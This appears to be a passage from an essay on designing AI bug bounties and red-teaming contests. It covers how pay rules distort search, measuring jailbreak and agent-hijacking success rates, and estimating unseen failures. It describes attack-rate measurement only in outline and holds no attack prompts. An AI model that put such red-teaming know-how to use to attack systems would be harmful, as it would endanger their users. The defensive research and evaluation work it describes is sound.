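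Game theorists have studied the same problem in physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses games in which a defender with too few guards to cover every target chooses how likely each target is to have one. The attacker learns these probabilities and attacks wherever the expected gain is highest. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on this model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used it to assign marshals to flights.

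The two-weakness example assumes that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, which is often false. A thief might sell stolen records for $1,000 and leave the company with a bill of $1 million. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets. The targets attract the attacker equally, but the defender gains more from catching the attacker at some than at others. Spending a third of the guard's time at each target best limits the attacker's gain, while splitting the time 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 gives the defender the best worst-case outcome. An organiser needs to know what the attacker values to predict the next target, and what it values itself to judge how much that attack would matter.

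Attackers may also strike several targets at once, and Korzhyk and colleagues show that some of their own results fail in that case. The result of the two-weakness example happens to still hold. If attackers exploit both weaknesses, the 30 to 10 split leaves them 2 in total, compared with 2.2 for the split that follows past attacks and 2.5 for the even split.

### How freely attackers switch

The ranking changes if attackers never switch and 90% of attacks always use the first weakness. With 40 hours, the average attack gains 1.85 under the even split, 1.0 under the 30 to 10 split and 0.75 under the split that follows past attacks. Putting all 40 hours into the first weakness is best, lowering the average to 0.65.

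*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) proves a general version of this contrast for a defender protecting several sites. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is chance events, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an intelligent opponent. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk. A search plan that copies threat frequencies may therefore be wrong whether or not attackers adapt.

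Real attackers probably fall somewhere between switching freely and repeating past attacks. Switching takes skill and time, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that some attackers will act without going to the trouble of finding out how a target is defended. Many also keep using what has worked before, as the large share of attacks on decade-old software flaws suggests. In the example, if some attackers switch freely and the rest stick to the old pattern, the 30 to 10 split beats the 36 to 4 split once more than about a third of them switch. Attackers may also move to another company's system. If that system offers them 1.2, only the 30 to 10 split is enough to drive them away.

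A defender may not have to predict any of this. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues argue in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) that learning from attacks can work as well as planning ahead. In their model, spending on defending a route into a system raises the attacker's cost of using it. After every attack, the defender moves some of the budget towards the routes that the attacker used. They prove that the attacker's return (gains divided by costs) comes arbitrarily close to the return against the best fixed defence if the contest lasts long enough. The defender doesn't need to know what attackers want, or that a route exists until someone uses it.

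Unlike matching a historical record, this reactive strategy keeps changing as attackers move. In the two-weakness example, a defender could work on whichever weakness attackers currently prefer. The defender would spend the first 20 hours on the more valuable one, until both offered 2, then alternate between them and finish with 30 and 10 hours, the best possible split.

Barth and colleagues' result depends on two conditions. No single attack can be catastrophic, since the defender has to survive early attacks to learn from them, and the defender must be able to move the budget without penalty. A bounty only partly meets the second condition. An organiser can change prices overnight, but searchers who know how to extract data may need months to become good at attacking payment systems.

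Barth and colleagues also describe a network in which an even split is best. An attacker can profit from breaking into a web server and can then attack a more valuable database behind it. Splitting the defence budget evenly between the two limits the attacker's return to 1. Spending it all on the web server allows a return of 5, and spending it all on the database lets the attacker take over the web server at no cost. The even split is best only because of this network's particular rewards and defence costs.

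### Rare and catastrophic harm

Some attacks do so much damage that waiting to learn from the first one is too dangerous. Suppose one category accounts for one attack in 10,000, but each of its attacks does 10,000 times the usual damage. That category causes about half of all harm, but an organiser who divided 1,000 hours of search by attack counts would give it six minutes. The record of past attacks may not even include the category, since a disaster with a 20% chance of happening each year has about a one in three chance of not happening in five years.

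Testing by use has the same difficulty with rare failures. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that it takes about 4.6 million successful tests to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. They see category testing as the only way to look for catastrophic failures, because the tester can create a category for each disaster and deliberately search for it.

This is a good argument for searching some rare categories, but a weaker one for searching every category equally. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and others that, when no test fails, the limit on possible failure costs is tightest if each category got tests in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the cost of a failure there. In the earlier program with 50 tests, this rule gives an even split if failures in the small category cost nine times as much as in the large one. If they cost 81 times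 as much, the small category should get 45 of the 50 tests. If the costs are the same, it should get only 5.

Searchers who spread their effort thinly may also find nothing difficult. The halving model assumes that every hour helps, but a searcher may need days to understand a payment system before finding a serious flaw in it. Suppose instead that each weakness in the two-weakness example takes 25 hours to find and remove completely, and that fewer hours achieve nothing. With 40 hours, the even split gives each weakness 20 hours and removes neither, so attackers still get 8. Both the 30 to 10 and the 36 to 4 splits remove the larger weakness and leave attackers with 2.

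Large contests can partly avoid this problem, because a crowd can spread its hours evenly across weaknesses even when each person concentrates on one. Four specialists who each spend 25 hours on a different weakness cover all four in depth. If each of them instead spent about six hours on every weakness, each weakness would still get about 25 hours in total, but perhaps nobody would get past the preliminaries.

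Even a deliberate and thorough search can miss rare failures. Frankl and colleagues warn that testers looking for rare failures may choose tests that don't match the program's actual faults. They also warn that category testing can't show how reliable the program has become.

### When nobody knows the frequencies

Chen and colleagues point out that testers often don't know how people will use a program, especially a new one. Use can also change over time and differ between customers. Organisers know even less about attacks on a new AI agent, since hardly any published figures could be used as attack rates.

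Even coverage is more attractive when testers don't know how likely each category is to fail. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argues that earlier comparisons favoured random testing by treating each category's failure rate as known. If the rates are uncertain, independent and equal on average, category testing can be up to $k$ times as likely as random testing to find a fault, where $k$ is the number of categories. For example, suppose ten categories each have a 1% chance of being completely broken, and nearly all use is in one of them. One test per category has a 9.6% chance of finding a fault. Ten tests in proportion to use would nearly all go to the popular category, where one test is enough to tell whether it is broken, so their chance is only about 1%.

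The two-weakness example shows how a defender's confidence should affect the split. Suppose the defender knows that one weakness offers attackers a gain of 8 and the other 2, but not which is which. With 40 hours, an even split leaves attackers a gain of 2 either way. A 30 to 10 split leaves 1 if the larger weakness gets the 30 hours and 4 if it gets the 10. To minimize the average gain, a defender with no idea which weakness is larger should split the hours evenly. One who is two-thirds sure should choose 25 and 15, and only one who is at least 80% sure should choose 30 and 10.

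Chen and colleagues describe a rule for defenders who want to limit the worst case without estimating probabilities. Each category gets one test, and each further test goes to the category with the fewest tests relative to its size. The result is close to testing in proportion to size, but every category is tested at least once.

All these arguments for breadth depend on a sensible list of categories. Suppose someone divides the small category in the 50-test program into nine. An even split over the resulting ten categories gives the large one only 5 tests. If the fault is there, the chance of finding it falls from 0.40 to 0.10. Testing in proportion to use would give 0.60. An even split also gives no hours to anything missing from the list, such as the theft of credentials in a contest about what models say and do. As Hamlet and Taylor observe, some set of categories would expose every fault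 in a program, but nobody can draw it up without knowing where the faults are.

They propose what they call suspicion testing, which puts extra tests where there is a specific reason to expect trouble. They suggest looking at code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that someone changed late in the project, or that makes its designer uneasy. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a tool that its developer connected last week. Searchers would not start with that tool if they divided their effort evenly or followed a record of past attacks.

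## Designing the pay and correcting the results

An organiser can reduce distortion in advance by changing what it pays for. It can correct some of the remaining distortion afterwards, but only if it kept the right records.

### Paying by harm

In the effort model, a single searcher averts the most harm when pay is proportional to harm weight, so the natural first step is to base pay on harm. Google's bounty for its AI products roughly does this. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data from one, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The effort model predicts that searchers would spend about 1.8 times as long on the first kind of attack if both were equally easy to find.

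Prices based on harm only work for vulnerabilities within a bounty's scope. Google excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues from its bounty, and asks people to report them through its products instead.

Someone also has to estimate the harm, and the estimates go out of date. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) explains that Firefox's graphics code will move into a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges. An attacker who breaks into that code will then gain less, so Mozilla no longer treats flaws there as full sandbox escapes, which can earn its top reward.

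An organiser can add a temporary bonus to draw more search to one area. Under Google's *Bonus Awards Rules*, reports on named targets earn an extra percentage during a set period, so a 50% bonus adds $500 to a $1,000 reward but little to the reward for a trivial flaw. In the effort model, a 50% bonus makes searchers spend 2.25 times as long on the target relative to others. But Google announces these bonuses in advance, so someone who finds a flaw the week before one starts has a reason to delay reporting it.

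### Bonuses that shrink as a category fills

A permanent coverage bonus keeps attracting searchers to a category that is no longer neglected. The organiser can avoid this by reducing the bonus with each accepted finding in the category. Suppose a finding normally earns $1,000, and the first in a category earns an extra 100%, the second 50%, the third 25%, and so on. The bonuses for that category cannot exceed $2,000 in total, and later findings still earn the normal $1,000.

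The bounty platform HackenProof shrinks the total reward for a flaw as more people report it. In the example in HackenProof's *[DD] Bounty Distribution Rules*, a flaw with one reporter has a weight of 1, while two reporters of the same flaw share a weight of 0.45 and three share 0.27. If these were the only flaws, the lone reporter would get 58% of the prize pool, each of the pair 13%, and each of the three 5%.

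Lowering the total payment for a flaw as more accounts report it should stop people from reporting one flaw through several accounts, since two accounts together earn less than one. But it also pays least for flaws that several people found, which attackers may also find easily. Shrinking only the bonus, rather than the whole payment, does less damage.

Searchers can respond to a shrinking bonus only if they know its current size. Publishing the number of findings in each category would let them work it out, but attackers could also use those counts to see where others are succeeding. Since early reports earn more, searchers may also submit half-finished work.

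### Quality floors

A floor, or minimum standard for paid findings, stops searchers from collecting a breadth bonus by submitting the easiest thing in each category. OpenAI (2026) set one in March for its public safety bounty, requiring attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least half the time. Mozilla now requires a simple test case that reproduces the flaw. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks for a working demonstration and tells searchers that one well-researched finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. These rules also make mass-produced AI reports easier to reject. The novelty experiments applied a harm threshold only in the analysis, so they don't show whether a floor in the pay rule improves the search.

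A minimum success rate can exclude dangerous attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail OpenAI's test, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The right minimum therefore depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets.

Judges also need to run each attack enough times to apply the minimum success rate fairly. If they run each attack ten times and require at least five successes, they will reject 38% of attacks that work half the time and accept 15% of attacks that work only 30% of the time.

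Mozilla has also reserved seven days for its own automated tools to find security issues, because some searchers had been racing the tools. This directs bounty money towards flaws that the tools miss. However, a searcher may do good work and earn nothing because a tool they can't see found the same flaw.

### One payment per cause

Bugcrowd recommends paying one reward per repair. In an AI contest, this rule would stop contestants from earning a full reward for every behaviour that a universal attack works on.

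Attacks on a language model are hard to group by cause because the model has no single line of code to fix. An organiser could ask the developer to make a repair, then rerun all the accepted attacks and treat those that no longer work as having one cause. This delays payment until after the repair. It can also go wrong if the developer installs a stricter filter, which might block many unrelated attacks and save the organiser money because they would be counted as one. Independent judges should therefore decide which attacks share a cause.

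Paying only for causes would give entrants no reason to test how many behaviours an attack works on, which the developer needs to know. A small extra payment for each further behaviour would fix this. Suppose a new cause earns $1,000 and each behaviour after the first earns $20. An entrant whose one template works on 21 behaviours then earns $1,400, while an entrant who finds two separate causes earns at least $2,000.

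### Separate pools and paid assignments

DARPA's semifinal multiplier gave the strongest teams the largest bonus for finding a new class of weakness. An organiser can avoid this by paying for breadth from a separate pool, with the same amount for each new class regardless of who finds it. This also caps spending on breadth, and the organiser can still use the main pool to reward severity.

Gray Swan's weekly contest partly separates rewards for success from rewards for attempts, without using money. Every successful attack earns 10 points towards a global ranking, and entrants receive a skill label for each behaviour they attempt. Rewarding attempts may encourage people to try behaviours they expect to fail at, although a half-hearted attempt could earn the same label as a serious one.

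If hardly anyone will search a category for only the chance of a reward, the organiser can pay for the search itself. Google has done this since 2015. Its *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* offer proven researchers and invited experts between $500 and $3,133.70 to examine new products, sensitive products or recent fixes. Recipients keep the grant even if they find nothing, and can claim the usual reward if they find a flaw. When asked why it didn't simply raise rewards, Google said it also benefits from knowing where bugs were hard to find.

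An organiser pays a grant even if the recipient barely looks, but pays a bonus only when someone finds a weakness. Google tells researchers only roughly how long to spend, and its survey about what they examined is optional. An organiser that wants to understand why a category has no reported weaknesses should require a record of the work before paying the full grant.

Another way to encourage search is to plant flaws. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes adding artificial bugs to a bounty to give people more reason to look for real ones, and argues that one is enough. Planted flaws could also help measure how thorough the search is. If searchers find nine of ten planted data leaks but only two of ten planted forbidden actions, a failure to find real flaws is much better evidence of their absence for data leaks than for forbidden actions. This measurement works only if the planted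 flaws are about as hard to find as real ones, and nobody should plant a dangerous flaw in a product that people are using.

### Why a search can't double as a survey

None of these pay rules lets the organiser use a list of findings to estimate how common each weakness is. That estimate requires attempts chosen without regard to their chance of success, but good searchers choose promising attacks, copy what works and drop what doesn't.

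Paying per cell encourages entrants to move on after their first success at each behaviour. Suppose half of all attempts work on one behaviour and one in 20 on another. An entrant will need an average of two attempts for the first and 20 for the second, but the list of findings will show one for each. The organiser can see the tenfold difference only by logging failed attempts.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish red teaming that shows a bad behaviour is possible (an "existence proof") from red teaming that measures how often it happens. They argue that comparing attack success rates requires a clear definition of success, a stated mix of attack goals and a consistent way of counting attempts.

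In one of their examples, a published comparison gave one method 392 tries at each harmful request but judged its rival on one output. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own test of a small Llama 2 model, they sent 160 requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak. At a setting that made the answers highly random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

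Judges' errors can also create false differences. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$m = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

where $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose attacks on two models truly succeed half the time. With $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 30%, the measured rate is 60%. With $t$ at 76% and $f$ at 16%, it is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but one model looks much safer.

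Logging attempts reveals some of these problems, but searchers still choose which attempts to make. The organiser therefore needs a separate sample in which it assigns the attempts. It could pay people a flat fee, assign categories at random, fix the number of attempts and hide each person's results from the others. With 100 independent attempts in a category and a 20% success rate, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. It would be wider if each person made several attempts, because one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

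This sample will find fewer weaknesses for the money than an open contest, since some people will spend hours on categories they are bad at. But it gives the organiser success rates that don't depend on which categories searchers expected to pay best.

### Reweighting the success rates

Suppose the assigned sample covers three categories equally and finds success rates of 5%, 20% and 35%. The average is 20%, but that describes real attacks only if attackers also divide their attempts equally. If category $c$ receives a share $s_c$ of real attempts and has a success rate of $r_c$, the expected success rate is

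$$R = \sum_c s_c r_c$$

| Share of real attempts in each category | Calculation | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | (5 + 20 + 35) / 3 | 20% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 4 + 3 + 1.75 | 8.75% |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 0.25 + 3 + 28 | 31.25% |

The same test results can therefore imply that fewer than one attack in 11 succeeds, or nearly one in three.

This correction depends mainly on real attackers succeeding at the same rates as the people in the sample. Real attackers may be more or less skilled, get more tries, or know less about the system. If they succeeded 10% of the time in the first category instead of 5%, the 8.75% figure would rise to 12.75%. The mix of attacks within each category also has to match the mix real attackers use, because a category can contain both easy and hard targets.

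The shares must count attempts in the same unit as the success rates. The categories must cover every attack of interest, because weighting cannot correct for a category that nobody tested. The shares also describe past attempts, so the result will go out of date if attackers move to whatever defenders have left weak.

Uncertainty about the shares makes the result uncertain too. Moving one percentage point of attacks from the first category to the third raises the result by 0.3 percentage points, because their success rates are 30 points apart. If the first category's share could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the other two split the rest three to one, the result could be anywhere from 12.5% (at a 60% share) to about 6.9% (at 90%).

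Uneven detection can matter even more. Suppose the 80%, 15% and 5% shares come from recorded attacks, but the defender is four times as likely to detect an attack in the first category as in the others. The true shares are then 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and the expected success rate is 14.4%. An organiser who knows nothing about the shares can say only that the expected success rate is between 5% and 35%. The shares would hardly matter if all three categories had about the same success rate.

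Even if the original shares are exactly right, the 8.75% figure also has a sampling margin of error of about 3.6 points, assuming 100 independent attempts per category.

A reweighted success rate still doesn't measure harm. With shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, the third category would account for 96% of the damage if each success in it did 100 times as much damage as a success in either of the other two.

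### Estimating what nobody has found

Reweighting deals with weaknesses that someone has observed. Statisticians also have methods for estimating what remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $f_1$ is the number of kinds of result seen exactly once. If testers keep seeing things for the first time, there are probably more to come.

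*STADS* (2018) applied this to fuzzing a program that reads images, counting each path through the program's code as a kind of result. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had reached 447 paths exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would reveal a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had reached 95 paths exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

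To estimate the total number of paths, *STADS* used the Chao1 formula:

$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of paths seen and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. The estimate was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the second estimate was too low.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for developers deciding when to stop testing. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, and the limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The developer needed to examine an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. With an AI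 judge, the developer needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

The basic version assumes that each test is an independent draw from the uses the system will face. If testers sample some tasks more often than they occur in real use, Li and colleagues weight each new failure by the task's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. In the reweighting example, the three weights would be 2.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The testers must know these ratios, and the method fails for any task they had no chance of drawing.

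Paid searchers break these assumptions because they learn from each other. Suppose 1,000 attempts reveal 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, so the Good–Turing estimate is 1.2%. Other entrants then hear about ten of these and reproduce each one once. Only two kinds have now been seen exactly once, so the estimate falls to 0.2%, although nobody has learned anything about what is still hidden.

A bounty that pays only for the first report can cause the opposite error. People who find a known flaw may not bother to report it, so a flaw that many people found looks as if only one person found it. The estimate of how many flaws remain is then too high.

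Even a single searcher's attempts are not independent, because people get better with practice. The same is true of fuzzers that use earlier results to choose new inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that such a fuzzer's chance of finding a given error rises over time, and they propose estimators that allow for this. Those estimators were built for fuzzers, and a crowd that changes what it looks for as the prize money changes may be harder to model.

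Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches. Geer (2015) explains it with frogs in a pond: catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. If two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ weaknesses, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, and two independent teams find 40 and 30 of them. The total can be estimated by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. The expected overlap is 12, which gives the correct total of 100. If the second team copies from the first and the overlap rises to 22, the estimate falls to 55. If a coverage bonus instead sends the teams to different categories and the overlap falls to 3, the estimate rises to 400. The organiser could mistake the effect of its own pay rule for a change in the system.

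Separating the teams doesn't fully solve the problem, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 50 easy weaknesses and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each finds about 40, with about 25 in common, so the estimate is 64 instead of the actual 100.

The error may not show in the result. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every one of several logs. In one simulation, the other logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one log could not record. The method's 95% intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet were barely wider than before. An organiser should therefore apply these methods to the assigned sample, with separate teams and flat pay, and treat the total as a rough guide.

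### What an event should publish

To test a contest for distortion, an outsider needs more than its list of findings. The organiser should publish:

- the pay rules, including tie-breaks and the time of any change
- the categories and the organiser's estimate of each one's harm weight, both fixed before the event
- every attempt, with a code for the searcher, the time, the target, the category and the result
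- the hours each searcher spent on each category, including those where they found nothing
- rejected and duplicate reports, and which findings shared a cause
- the payment for each finding
- the judges' error rates for each target and category, based on a sample that experts checked

The organiser can withhold the text of the attacks. It should publish the results of the assigned sample separately from the contest results.

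The hours spent on each category matter most. In the effort model, the flat-pay searcher found 32 cases of harmful text, 8 data leaks and 2 forbidden actions. Those counts don't show whether harmful text was easy to find or simply got most of the searcher's time. If the organiser also publishes the hours, which were 64, 16 and 4, an outsider can divide each count by the square root of its hours to work out how easy each category is to search: 4, 2 and 1. With harm weights of 1, 1 and 8, the outsider can also calculate that the search averted 56 units of harm out of a possible 84. With real data, the outsider would first have to check how quickly returns diminish.

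Organisers already publish some of this information. IMDA (2026) reported how much time and how many techniques one participant in Singapore's contest needed to succeed in English and in Khmer. But organisers have to plan in advance what to record. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that faults in success rates are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own study because the existing logs weren't good enough.

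### A trial of the bonus

Even complete records can't show what searchers would have done under another pay rule. A randomised trial could.

An organiser could recruit 600 searchers and divide them into 60 groups of ten. The groups would be matched on past results, because a few people usually find most of the serious weaknesses. The organiser would then randomly assign 20 groups to flat pay, 20 to a coverage bonus and 20 to pay based on harm weight. Randomising individuals in one shared contest wouldn't work, because people on flat pay could copy attacks from people with a bonus. Each group would need its own leaderboard and its own copy of the system.

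All three pay rules should have the same quality floor and the same expected total pay. Otherwise, as in the novelty experiments, a difference in results could come from the amount of pay rather than from how searchers earn it. Judges shouldn't know which rule a searcher is working under.

Before the trial, the organiser should commit to a main measure, such as the total harm weight of the separate causes that each group finds. Hours per category would show whether the bonus shifted effort. If it did, but the total harm weight fell, the bonus distorted the search harmfully, judged by those weights. The developer could also repair each group's copy of the system using only that group's findings, then have new attackers try to do as much damage as possible. This would show whether the bonus had left the system easier to damage.

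Severe weaknesses are too rare for the organiser of an ordinary bounty to run this trial quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of severe findings at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser would need about 23 under flat pay and 46 under the bonus, even if findings arrived independently. In the data that Wang and colleagues analysed, Google received about one bug in its most sensitive products every three months before the reward increase. At that rate, the flat-pay half of the trial would take nearly six years.

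Planting severe weaknesses in test copies would make the trial practical. If flat-pay groups found an average of two each, 20 of them would produce 40 severe findings in a single event. The organiser should plant the weaknesses in both popular and neglected categories, then repeat the trial with a different mix. Otherwise, the organiser could guarantee the bonus's success by planting the worst weaknesses in categories that people would search only if offered the bonus.
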